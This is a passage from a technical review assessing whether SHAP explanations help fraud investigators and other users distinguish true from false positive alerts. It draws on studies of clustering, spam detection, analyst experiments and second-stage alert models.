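The sample is probably also small, with the average for true positives coming from a few dozen payments. Only about 40 of the 100 highest-scoring payments were frauds, yet the best model had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.766. Both figures can be correct only if the test data contain fewer than about 75 frauds.

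Evidence on which features appear in the explanations comes mostly from examples. Laine (2026), in *Insurance Fraud Detection Using Supervised Machine Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trained a gradient boosting model on 15,420 vehicle insurance claims, 6% of them fraudulent. In one correctly flagged claim, the main reason for the flag was that the policyholder had caused the accident. In a wrongly flagged claim, most of the other features lowered the score, but that same feature and an all-perils policy outweighed them. Laine found the same two features behind many other false positives and took this as a sign that the data lack the information needed to do better. Features that lower the score do not necessarily reveal a false positive. In one of the true positives, the driver's age of 20 also lowered the score strongly, although drivers aged 20 or younger had a higher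 fraud rate in the data.

Two other papers give examples that match Milliman's argument that the same features raise the score in both correct and false alerts. In *Explainable artificial intelligence models using SHAP enhanced CatBoost, Bi-GRU with attention*, the amount claimed is one of the main signs of fraud, and the false positives are mostly valid claims for large sums. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies SHAP to a model that flags toxic comments. Insults get high attributions in the correct alerts, and in some false alerts a single swear word or political term gets a high attribution even though the comment is harmless in context. These examples don't show how often this happens.

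### Clusters and rules

A direct test is to sort the alerts by their SHAP values and see whether the false positives end up together. *On the Suitability of SHAP Explanations for Refining Classifications* (Arslan, Lebichot and colleagues, 2022) did this with four datasets. Adult contains census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Heloc and German Credit contain credit applications. The fourth is a private set of 29,200 transactions from the bank BGL BNP Paribas, with 10 features. The researchers, from the University of Luxembourg and the bank, trained a gradient boosting model on each dataset and compared the SHAP features of the true and false positives with the original features.

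They first grouped the alerts with k-means, an algorithm that puts similar cases into the same cluster without knowing the outcomes. To measure how well the clusters matched the outcomes, they used adjusted mutual information (AMI):

$$AMI(U,V)=\frac{MI(U,V)-\mathbb{E}[MI(U,V)]}{\text{avg}(H(U),H(V))-\mathbb{E}[MI(U,V)]}.$$

$U$ is the division into clusters and $V$ is the division into true and false positives. The entropy $H$ measures the uncertainty in a division, and the mutual information $MI$ measures how much knowing one division reduces the uncertainty about the other. Even random clusters match the outcomes to some extent, so the formula subtracts the $MI$ expected from random clusters. AMI is 1 for identical divisions and around 0 for a match no better than chance.

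Their second method, subgroup discovery, does use the outcomes. It searches for rules such as "if the attribution for new provider is above 1, the alert is a false positive". It rates each rule by its lift, which is the share of false positives among the alerts that match the rule divided by their share among all alerts. In the insurance example, 28 of the 50 alerts from new providers are false positives, compared with 38 of all 100 alerts, so this rule has a lift of 0.56 / 0.38 = 1.47.

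| Dataset | Alerts that are false | AMI, original features | AMI, SHAP features | Mean lift of 50 rules, original features | Mean lift of 50 rules, SHAP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 20% | 0.004 | 0.084 | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| Heloc | 23% | 0.004 | 0.024 | 1.23 | 1.43 |
| German Credit | 2.4% | −0.010 | 0.030 | 5.38 | 30.56 |
| Bank fraud | 2.0% | 0.047 | −0.017 | 35.85 | 48.00 |

With SHAP features, AMI rose on three datasets and fell on the bank's fraud data, but every value was close to zero. AMI slightly understates the match here, because five or six clusters can't perfectly match a division into two groups, even if each cluster contains only one kind of alert. On the Adult data, the SHAP clusters removed about 15% of the uncertainty about whether an alert was false, compared with 1% for clusters of the original features, but this is still far from separating false alerts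 from true ones. On the bank's data, the SHAP clusters did no better than chance.

Rules gave a better result than clusters. Arslan and colleagues compared the mean lift for the best 10, 20 and 50 rules and for all rules, and SHAP features had the higher lift in 12 of these 16 comparisons for rules that find false positives. On the bank's data, their lift was lower with 10 and 20 rules and higher with 50 or more. Rules can succeed where clusters fail because the rule search uses the outcomes to look for small groups of false positives, which have little effect on how well whole clusters match the outcomes.

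The first column of the table comes from the maximum lifts. A rule for false positives has the highest possible lift when it matches only false positives, and that lift is 1 divided by their share of all alerts. The best rules on the bank's data reached 50.5, so about 2% of the alerts were false (1 / 50.5). The best rules for true positives had a lift of 1.02, which confirms that about 98% were true. In the card data, at least 81% of the alerts were false. The bank's dataset is therefore weak evidence of how such rules would work in a normal fraud queue, where an investigator looks for a few frauds among many false alerts.

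Lift also doesn't depend on how many alerts a rule covers, so a rule that matches a single alert reaches the maximum if that alert is a false positive. German Credit has only 1,000 cases, so it can't contain more than 24 false positives, and its jump in lift from 5.38 to 30.56 may rest on very few of them. On Adult, where false positives are common, the improvement is modest. The average subgroup contained 32% false positives with SHAP features and 28% with the original ones.

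Arslan and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage for false positives, with a p-value of 0.0125 for the mean lift. But a Wilcoxon test on four datasets can't give a p-value below 0.06, so they must have counted several lists of rules from each dataset as separate observations. Those lists overlap, since the best 10 rules are also among the best 20, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

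SHAP features can only put the information in the original features into a form that is easier for a simple method to use. Arslan and colleagues likewise describe SHAP as a transformation that may make the groups easier to separate. An alert's SHAP values add up to its score minus the average, so clusters and rules built on them can also pick out alerts with low scores, which are more often false. The original features don't include the score. The study didn't test the score by itself, so the advantage of SHAP features may come partly from the score, which the investigator already has.

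### Distance from a typical true positive

A study of spam does include that comparison. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *X-MAP*, propose a method that flags a message as a likely error if its explanation is unlike those of correctly classified messages. It has four stages:

1. Train a classifier on 10,017 features of each message, nearly all of them words and phrases. The study used logistic regression, a support vector machine and naive Bayes.
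2. Calculate the SHAP values, separate the positive from the negative ones, and keep the 200 top-ranked features on each side. The ranking favours features with large attributions that occur in many messages.
3. Group these features into 10 topics with non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds features that tend to have high attributions in the same messages. Add up each message's attributions by topic. The average over all true positives, converted to shares, is the true-positive profile. The true negatives get a profile of their own.
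4. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a new message's topic shares and the profile. A message classified as spam is compared with the true-positive profile, and a large divergence counts as a sign of a false positive.

The published figures are for a collection of text messages, and a set of phishing emails showed the same pattern. With logistic regression, the average divergence from the true-positive profile was 0.21 for true positives and 0.55 for false positives. The standard deviation was 0.14 in both groups, so they overlap little. This looks like strong evidence against Milliman's claim that the explanations are similar.

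Zhang and colleagues also tested three uncertainty methods that use only the classifier's output probabilities. With two classes all three gave the same results, because they depend on the same single number. In effect, they rank the alerts by score and treat the lowest as the most doubtful. The AUROC figures here are for telling false positives from true ones:

| Classifier | Divergence, true positives | Divergence, false positives | AUROC, best X-MAP version | AUROC, uncertainty alone |
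|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.976 | 0.937 |
| Support vector machine | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.957 | 0.973 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.948 | 0.982 |

The explanations differed clearly for all three classifiers, but X-MAP beat plain uncertainty only for logistic regression. The gap between the two methods is larger when each is set to reject 95% of the false positives. At that setting, X-MAP would also reject 9% of the true positives with logistic regression, while plain uncertainty would reject 63%. With the support vector machine, X-MAP would reject 24% and uncertainty 12%, and with naive Bayes, 45% and 15%.

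The comparison also favours X-MAP, because the table shows the best of eight versions for each classifier. The 0.976 comes from a version that measures how evenly the attributions are spread over similar topics. The basic version described above reached 0.941 with logistic regression, about the same as uncertainty alone. So the gap between 0.21 and 0.55 does not show that explanations contain much information missing from the score. A false positive that barely passes the threshold will tend to have fewer or weaker spam words than a typical true positive, which can affect both its score and its topic shares.

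Another experiment comes closer to isolating what the explanations add. Zhang and colleagues used an uncertainty method to reject enough messages to catch 95% of the errors, then used X-MAP to accept some of the rejected messages again. If the explanations added nothing, X-MAP would restore correct and incorrect predictions at about the same rate. With logistic regression, it restored 94% of the correct predictions and 15% of the errors. The rates were 86% and 53% with the support vector machine, and 95% and 76% with naive Bayes. These figures combine messages classified as spam with those classified as legitimate.

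X-MAP did restore correct predictions more often each time. But the rejected messages still vary widely in score (with logistic regression, they include 63% of true positives), so the score may explain part of the difference. The study did not compare messages with the same score, which would settle this. Logistic regression, for which X-MAP worked best, also made the most errors of the three models, so the explanations may have added more there only because its scores were less informative.

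Zhang and colleagues used a language model to generate extra messages until spam and legitimate messages were balanced, so their data may not resemble real inboxes. They used half of the messages for training and half for testing, but they do not say which half the profiles came from. If it was the test half, each profile was built using every true positive later compared with it but no false positives, which would make the true positives look slightly closer to the profile than they should.

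### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in their data, classifiers and measures. The card study could have found 54% and 55% even if the features were different. X-MAP compared the features themselves but mixed their effect with that of the score. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) removes the difference in data by comparing two language classifiers on the same test set. Both detect biased sentences in news articles. Ghosh calculated SHAP values for 100 true positives from each model and for all of their false positives, 37 from one model and 12 from the other.

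For the first model, the 100 words with the highest attributions were of nearly the same kinds in true and false positives, mainly judgmental words such as "dubious". For the second model, judgmental words dominated the true positives, but the false positives had more function words and words about time. The average attribution per word was larger in false positives than in true positives for the first model, and smaller for the second. On the same data, the kinds of words therefore offered little to tell the two groups apart for the first model but apparently more for the second, as one would expect if separation depends on the errors a particular model makes.

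The sample is too small to conclude much from this. Twelve sentences contain only a few hundred words, so a list of the top 100 runs out of judgmental words and has to include ones like "the" and "of". That could partly explain the shift in the second model. Ghosh also describes the first model's false positives inconsistently, saying in one place that judgmental words dominate them and in another that function words and words about time do. The clearest finding is that the same word can raise the score in both true and false positives. In the first model, "illegal" raised it by 0.35 on average in true positives and 0.14 in false ones. In the second, "claims" and related forms raised it in both groups. A word can be a sign of bias in one sentence and neutral reporting in another, and its bar in the chart does not show which.

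Wrong labels can also make true and false positives look more alike than they are. Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained language models to detect spam and phishing and then read some of the apparent errors. One "false positive" was a classic advance-fee scam that the dataset labels as legitimate. The alert was correct, so SHAP gave high attributions to words such as "transaction" and "confidence", as it would for any correctly detected scam. When they used their best model to check 54,743 emails, its confident predictions contradicted 18% of the labels. That figure would also include the model's own confident mistakes, so it is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

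Fraud data have the same problem, since a claim not proven fraudulent is usually recorded as legitimate. Laine notes that the vehicle insurance data may contain many undetected frauds. In the insurance example, suppose investigators miss 10 of the 40 frauds among the home visits and close them as false positives. The recorded precision for home visits falls from 80% to 60%, and ranking home visits above the rest gives an AUROC of 0.58 instead of 0.69, although neither the claims nor their explanations have changed.

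## Can people spot false positives with the help of an explanation?

Even if an explanation contains information that the score lacks, an investigator still has to notice that information and interpret it correctly. Only experiments can show whether people manage this. The useful ones compare people who see the case, score and explanation with people who see only the case and score, since investigators already have the score.

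### Students judging alerts

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) reports the experiments closest to this question. In these experiments, 159 people, mostly students with basic knowledge of explainable machine learning, judged whether alerts from a classifier were true or false positives. They always saw the case's feature values, its score and the model's average score, and in some tasks they also saw a SHAP chart.

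The first experiment tested 102 students from an undergraduate machine learning course. The model was a random forest that predicted high incomes from five features of the Adult census data. Each student judged ten alerts twice, first without the SHAP values and then with them, so differences between students or between alerts could not affect the comparison. The students were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% of the time with it.

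A difference that is not statistically significant proves little by itself, because a small study can miss a real effect. Weerts and colleagues therefore added an equivalence test to check whether the data contradicted a true difference of at least five percentage points in either direction. The data did contradict it, so SHAP neither helped nor hurt these students by as much as five points.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond these ten alerts. The test treats 978 answers as independent, although they all concern the same ten census records. The students had also just judged each alert without SHAP, so some may have kept their first answer. Each alert had only five features, so they could take in the whole case without help.

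The second experiment avoided the last two problems. Its 57 participants, mainly graduate and doctoral students, judged alerts from a model that predicted whether pupils at two Portuguese schools would pass mathematics, based on 13 features of each pupil. One group saw SHAP values only for the first set of alerts, and the other group only for the second. Nobody judged the same alert twice. To check whether SHAP helps more when it agrees with intuition, Weerts and colleagues had first asked 20 students which feature values they would expect to raise or lower the prediction.

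In the second experiment, SHAP again had no significant effect, whether or not it agreed with intuition, but the estimate was much less precise. For an explanation that neither agrees nor disagrees with intuition, the estimated effect was 0.12 in log-odds, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.71 to 0.96. Across that interval, someone who would be right 60% of the time without SHAP could be right anywhere from 42% to 80% of the time with it. This experiment therefore can't rule out a large benefit or harm, and the evidence that SHAP makes little difference comes from the first.

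### What SHAP changed in their reasoning

After the first experiment, the students discussed the alerts in groups and wrote 22 reports on how one could have told the true from the false positives. They cited the feature values most often, followed by the score. When a SHAP explanation seemed sensible, they took it as evidence that the alert was correct. When it seemed odd, they usually corrected the score in their heads. For example, one group thought a score was too low because a capital gain had reduced it, which made no sense to them. SHAP rarely changed what a student believed.

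Weerts and colleagues worry that people rely on the score, because raw scores are often badly calibrated. Trusting a prediction because its explanation is sensible is also risky, since false positives often have sensible explanations.

In the second experiment, participants gave a reason for every answer, and SHAP affected the reasons they gave. For one alert, 2 of 20 people without SHAP values mentioned the pupil's number of absences, compared with 11 of 29 people with them. For another, 1 of 17 people without SHAP values mentioned higher education, compared with 8 of 27 with them. Weerts and colleagues found such shifts in five of the 14 alerts, mostly for features with large SHAP values. They found no case in which SHAP made people overlook a feature they would otherwise have used. They probably overestimated the size of the shifts, because they looked only at words whose frequency differed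 by more than 20 percentage points between the groups.

Drawing attention to a feature helps only if a closer look at it can show whether the positive is true or false. The students had only the numbers already on the screen, unlike an investigator with access to other records.

### Fraud analysts at an online retailer

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 1,300 past payments to an online retailer. The study used only payments with middling scores from the retailer's own model, a variant of a random forest, because the retailer leaves such payments for people to decide.

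The analysts worked in three stages, first with only the data on each payment, then with the score added, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six features with the largest attributions, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it. It came from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a case through each decision tree and credits every change in the prediction to the feature used at that step.

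| Shown to the analysts | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 |
| With LIME | 300 | 59% | 27% | 10% | 50 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 57% | 26% | 13% | 43 |
| With SHAP | 300 | 60% | 31% | 12% | 46 |

Half of the payments were fraudulent, so tossing a coin would give an accuracy of 50%. The analysts' accuracy was 62% without the score and 51% with it. Adding explanations seemed to recover most of the loss. The drop was significant by the study's lenient standard (p = 0.08), but the recovery was not. By a simple calculation, chance alone would produce a gap as large as SHAP's 9 points about once in 18 comparisons, and the study made three. Jesus and colleagues still list the improvement among their main conclusions.

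They also measured how much the explanations varied. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 features, while SHAP used 89 and TreeInterpreter 107. One feature appeared in 90% of LIME's explanations, and a feature listed for nearly every payment can't help much in telling one payment from another. The analysts rated LIME less helpful than the other two for deciding quickly.

### A repeat closer to real work

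In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, including Jesus, repeated the experiment with the same retailer, the same three analysts and new payments. The retailer scores payments from 0 to 1,000. It automatically approves the 82% that score below 500 and declines the 3% that score above 617. Analysts mostly work on the payments in between. Scores within this band differ little, so the extra information from an explanation could be especially useful there.

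The new study differed from the first in five main ways:

- About 15% of the payments were fraudulent, which is the true rate among those the analysts review. The first study had raised the rate to 50%.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work.
- The main measure was the money lost through wrong decisions.
- Two conditions used placebo explanations. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the seconds in the time of the payment.
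- Each condition had 500 payments, up from 200 or 300.

The money measure, which Amarasinghe and colleagues call percent dollar regret, is the loss from wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. With their cost estimates it comes to

$$\text{regret}=\frac{0.8\,V_{\text{legitimate, declined}}+3\,V_{\text{fraud, approved}}}{4\,V_{\text{legitimate}}},$$

where each $V$ is the total value of the payments in that group. A legitimate payment brings in its own value and three times as much in future purchases, hence the 4. Declining it costs 0.8 times its value, because the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). A fraud that gets through costs three times its value, partly because it attracts more fraud.

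Regret can rank decisions very differently from accuracy. Approving every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But if all payments had the same value, it would produce a regret of about 13%, worse than the analysts' regret in any condition.

| Shown to the analysts | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per payment |
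|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 77% | 49% | 19% | 79 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82% | 49% | 12% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 82% | 38% | 11% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 81% | 41% | 12% | 66 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83% | 39% | 8% | 58 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 83% | 39% | 10% | 56 |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81% | 30% | 10% | 62 |

This time, the score raised accuracy and saved 28 seconds per payment, though regret did not change significantly. About 22 of those seconds came from fewer referrals to senior colleagues. The share of payments referred fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, and the study counts each referral as ten minutes.

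Explanations brought no significant improvement in regret, accuracy or referrals, and the random features did about as well as the real ones. SHAP added 16 seconds per payment and TreeInterpreter added 14. Yet the analysts felt better informed. In the longer 2022 version of the paper, they were sure of their decision for 24% of payments with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. LIME also had the highest regret, although the difference from the others was not significant. The analysts gave the placebo explanations low ratings, but their decisions were no worse with them.

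Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the share of frauds caught is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. A modest benefit is therefore still possible, and the study did not include an equivalence test like the one by Weerts and colleagues. Practice may also have affected the results, because all three analysts started with the data alone, then got the score, then the explanations, with the placebos last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest practice as a reason why the analysts were slower with SHAP, the first kind of explanation they saw, than with random features.

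### Which design changes altered the result

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different result to their more realistic design, especially the true fraud rate and the monetary measure. They also say that the first study found a statistically significant gain from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues did not report one. The second study's finding of no gain therefore contrasts with an uncertain gain in the first.

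If the analysts in the first study had caught the same shares of frauds and declined the same shares of legitimate payments at a fraud rate of 15%, their accuracy would have been 72% with the score alone and 79% with SHAP. If all payments had the same value, regret would have been about 14% with the score alone and 12% with SHAP. Explanations would still have looked helpful, so neither the fraud rate used to calculate accuracy nor the money measure removes the gain.

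The two studies differ mainly in how the analysts performed with the score alone. In the first study they caught 25% of frauds and declined 20% of legitimate payments, and in the second they caught 49% and declined 12%. Their results with SHAP changed less, with the share of frauds caught rising from 31% to 38% and the share of legitimate payments declined falling from 12% to 11%. Explanations looked good in the first study mainly because the comparison group did badly.

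It is unclear why analysts did so badly at the score-only stage. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect about one payment in seven to be fraudulent may judge poorly when half are, but the other stages of the first study had the same mismatch. Chance may also have played a part, because the score-only stage had just 200 payments. On the few that all three analysts reviewed, they agreed no more often than chance would predict. The second study changed everything at once, so it can't separate these causes. Its most useful addition is the placebo conditions, in which analysts did as well with meaningless lists of features as with real ones.

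### Choosing between heat maps

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of image classifiers on 950 people recruited online. One method was GradCAM, which makes a heat map of the parts of a picture that count most towards a given class. In the main task, participants saw a photo of a bird with four heat maps, each for a different species, and chose the one they thought belonged to the correct species. The species names were hidden, so knowing about birds did not help. Participants chose correctly for 71.2% of the photos the model had classified correctly and for 26.4% of those it had misclassified, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

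These figures do not show that people can recognise a correct prediction, because participants did not know which species the model had chosen and so were not judging its choice. The most convincing heat map often belongs to the species the model chose, so someone who always picks that map will do well when the model is right and badly when it is wrong, without detecting any errors. In a related task, participants tried to pick the species the model had predicted. They succeeded 69% of the time when the model was right and 54% when it was wrong, so the maps often did reveal the model's prediction.

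An investigator sees one explanation and has to decide whether the alert is correct, without such a set of alternatives to compare. A chart for "legitimate" would add no information, because a fraud classifier has only two classes and the SHAP values for "legitimate" are those for "fraud" with the signs reversed.

In another task, closer to spotting false positives, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed it. With GradCAM on the bird photos, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. The gap was widest for ProtoPNet, a model that matches parts of a photo to stored examples, at 73.2% and 53.6%.

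In the card payments example, with 136 true and 998 false positives, an investigator who believed alerts at the GradCAM rates would accept 98 of the true positives and 671 of the false ones. The precision of the accepted alerts would be 13%, compared with 12% for all alerts.

Kim and colleagues attribute people's belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for reasons to agree with what they see. The study had no group without explanations, because with the species names hidden that group would have had nothing to judge, so it can't show how much of the belief the explanations caused.

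### Explanations that make errors look right

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Studies that include a group without explanations can measure whether explanations increase it. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) found a small effect with handwritten digits. People rated the classifier's mistakes as slightly more correct if they also saw similar digits from its training data. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose from 1.62 to 1.82 in one experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in another. Ratings of correct classifications hardly changed. Participants still recognised the mistakes, as expected, since they could read the digits themselves.

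Investigators can't see at a glance whether a payment is fraudulent, so they may be easier to persuade. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 participants. The participants accepted the AI's decisions more often when they saw explanations, even when the decisions were wrong.

How much harm this does depends on precision. Suppose an investigator accepts a share $a$ of the true positives and a share $b$ of the false positives, and let $\pi$ be the precision of the alerts. The share of correct judgments is

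$$A=\pi a+(1-\pi)(1-b).$$

If explanations raise both $a$ and $b$ by $d$, accuracy changes by $d(2\pi-1)$. Accepting 10 percentage points more of both the true and the false alerts raises accuracy by 6 points when precision is 80%, but lowers it by 7.6 points when precision is 12%. In both cases, the investigator is no better at telling true alerts from false ones. An explanation that seems to help in a study where the AI is mostly right could therefore lower accuracy in a fraud queue where most alerts are false.

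Recent experiments suggest that explanations often change how much people rely on an AI overall, without helping them tell when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model made people rely more on the AI's predictions without making them more accurate. Fewer people outperformed the AI when the explanations were persuasive than when they were neutral or absent.

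An explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but the explanation made them more confident. Judging by the test statistics, the study had only about 27 participants, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it matches what the fraud analysts reported.

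Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, compared several kinds of explanation for an AI's answers to questions about a text. Half of the answers were wrong, and the 136 participants accepted 261 of the 544 wrong answers they saw. Participants did not do significantly better with any of the explanations than without one. Accuracy was highest, at 81%, with highlighted words that participants found among the least helpful, but it was 79% for the same questions without any explanation. With explanations written by ChatGPT, accuracy was 68%, compared with 73% without. Participants who trusted the AI more also did worse. This is partly due to the study's design, since trust is a poor strategy when half the answers are wrong, but trust is also a poor strategy in a queue where most alerts are false.

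Some people may not look closely at explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the researchers had expected participants to read every explanation in detail, but found that some did not. Others may read explanations without understanding the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues trained people to predict a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted parts of a chart. Even when the highlighting was fully correct, only some participants did much better than chance. People who can't predict what a model will decide are unlikely to tell from its explanation that a decision is wrong.

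The fraud analysts did not over-rely on alerts in the same way. They declined 17% of payments with the score alone and 12% to 16% with real explanations, so if anything they followed the alerts less often when they had explanations. The content of the explanations is probably not the reason, since they also declined only 13% with placebo explanations. Results from people with no experience of a task may not carry over to professionals who deal with false alarms every day.

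### Where explanations have helped

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) describes the findings as inconsistent, with some studies reporting improvements and others negligible or harmful effects. One source of confusion is that some studies compare AI plus explanations with no AI at all. In an earlier trial by Lundberg and others, five anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen better when they had both a model's prediction and its SHAP explanation than when they had neither. As Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, the prediction alone might have helped as much. Pafla and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found only nine suitable studies among hundreds, and these showed no significant benefit of explanations over AI assistance alone.

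The best contrary evidence comes from medicine. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) compares 76 dermatologists' diagnoses of melanoma when they saw only an AI's predictions and when they also saw explanations. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on positive cases and on negative cases, from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). General over-reliance is unlikely to explain this, because raising the acceptance rates of true and false positives by the same amount would leave balanced accuracy unchanged. But the gain was small and uneven. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) also reports a benefit.

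*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), a study of genetic syndromes that doctors can recognise from a patient's face, provides a weaker hint that explanations help. On average, wrong AI predictions lowered participants' confidence by 0.154 with explanations and by 0.056 without, while correct predictions raised it by 0.409 with explanations and by 0.296 without. Both differences are in the hoped-for direction, but the uncertainty in these averages is large.

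Explanations may suit medical images better than payment data. A dermatologist can look at the part of the mole that an explanation points to and judge whether it looks suspicious, but a fraud analyst who reads that the amount raised the score learns nothing new about the payment. Expertise matters too. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of studies with clinicians, found that wrong AI advice often made diagnoses worse, but that experts were less likely to follow it. It also found that clinicians agreed with wrong advice less often than with correct advice, so they have some ability to spot errors.

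People might also get better with practice if they learned how their decisions turned out. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) makes this argument in response to a meta-analysis in which people working with AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. It attributes that result to too little attention to learning. The fraud analysts received no feedback during the second experiment, although they do in their normal work. In interviews afterwards, they asked to see how the highlighted features had matched past decisions, which the bars alone do not show.

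## How does a second model trained on alerts work, and what limits it?

A second model can learn from the insurer's closed investigations, which show how similar alerts turned out. An explanation of the first model's score does not include that information. Zitouni and colleagues propose such a second model in their Milliman note.

### Milliman's recipe

The recipe has five steps:

1. Train the first model on past claims with known outcomes.
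2. Run it on the same claims and keep only those it flags.
3. Relabel each of these alerts as a true or a false positive.
4. Train a second model to predict the new label.
5. Apply SHAP to the second model.

When the first model flags a new claim, the second model estimates the probability that the alert is a true positive. The SHAP explanation of this estimate starts from the average probability among alerts, not among all claims, and shows which features moved this alert's probability above or below that average. An investigator can then see why an alert is probably a false positive.

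The labels in step 3 contain no new information. Among alerts, "true positive" is just another name for a fraudulent claim and "false positive" for a legitimate one. The second model is therefore an ordinary fraud classifier trained on a small part of the data. Whether the first model flags a claim depends only on the claim's features $X$, so for every combination of features that it flags,

$$P(Y=1\mid X,\ \text{flagged})=P(Y=1\mid X).$$

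Both models estimate the same probability. If they use the same features, the second model can help only by estimating that probability better among the alerts.

### The insurance alerts again

The original insurance model gives clinic type a weight of zero, and its 100 alerts all have a score of 0.62 and the same SHAP values. Suppose 40 of them come from specialist clinics, and the investigations end like this:

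| Clinic | Alerts | Frauds | Legitimate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 40 | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| Other | 60 | 58 | 2 | 97% |
| All | 100 | 62 | 38 | 62% |

Specialist care may cost more, which would make a high billing rate a weaker sign of fraud at these clinics. A second model with clinic type as an input would learn to assign the two groups fraud probabilities of 10% and 97%. If the insurer sets aside every alert below 50%, investigators examine 60 alerts instead of 100. They avoid 36 of the 38 false positives and miss 4 of the 62 frauds, and precision rises from 62% to 97%.

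SHAP assigns zero to "new provider" and "high billing rate" when past alerts are the background data, because every alert has both. It assigns clinic type −52 percentage points for a specialist clinic and +35 for any other. These values are informative because the second model learned from the outcomes of past alerts.

A second model that receives only the first model's marginal SHAP values can't separate the groups. Its inputs are 2.0, 1.8 and 0 for all 100 alerts, so it can do no better than predict a 62% chance of fraud for every alert. Conditional SHAP values could differ between the groups. A second model learns from past outcomes which values go with fraud, so it could use even misleading values, but giving it the original features is simpler.

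The first model gives no weight to clinic type, even though it is informative among the alerts, because the model is fitted to all the claims. If new providers and high billing rates occur independently, only 2% of claims have both, so the 100 alerts come from about 5,000 claims. Logistic regression sets the weight for clinic type so that the predicted number of frauds at specialist clinics matches the actual number across all 5,000. Among the alerts, the model predicts 25 frauds at specialist clinics, but there are only 4. If these clinics have 21 more frauds than predicted among the other 4,900 claims, the errors cancel out and the weight is zero. The second model trains only on the alerts, so errors on other claims can't offset the error there.

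### Meta-learning, stacking and meta-labelling

Zitouni and colleagues call the second model a meta-learning model. "Meta-learning" more often means learning to learn, where a system uses experience to improve how models are chosen or trained. For example, *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) describes a small neural network that takes a summary of a whole dataset and predicts which methods will best find its wrong labels. In *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026), an inner loop trains a model, and an outer loop checks it on a small set of clean data and adjusts the weight of each training label. Neither system sorts one classifier's alerts into true and false.

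Fraud researchers have long used "meta-learning" in a sense closer to Milliman's. In *Meta-learning in distributed data mining systems*, Prodromidis, Chan and Stolfo define it loosely as "learning from learned knowledge". They train several classifiers on separate databases, such as those of different banks, and run them all on a common validation set. Another model then learns from the classifiers' predictions and, in one version, from the original features as well. Pun (2011), in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection using a Meta-learning Strategy*, uses the term for a method aimed at false alarms.

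The version without the original features is also called stacking, which David Wolpert proposed in 1992. Ting and Witten (2011), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, tested it with three first-level classifiers on ten datasets. Stacking worked reliably only when the second level received the classifiers' probabilities, not just their chosen classes. With probabilities and a linear model at the second level, it had a lower error rate than the best single classifier on nine datasets and the same rate on the tenth. The advantage was statistically significant on the four largest datasets.

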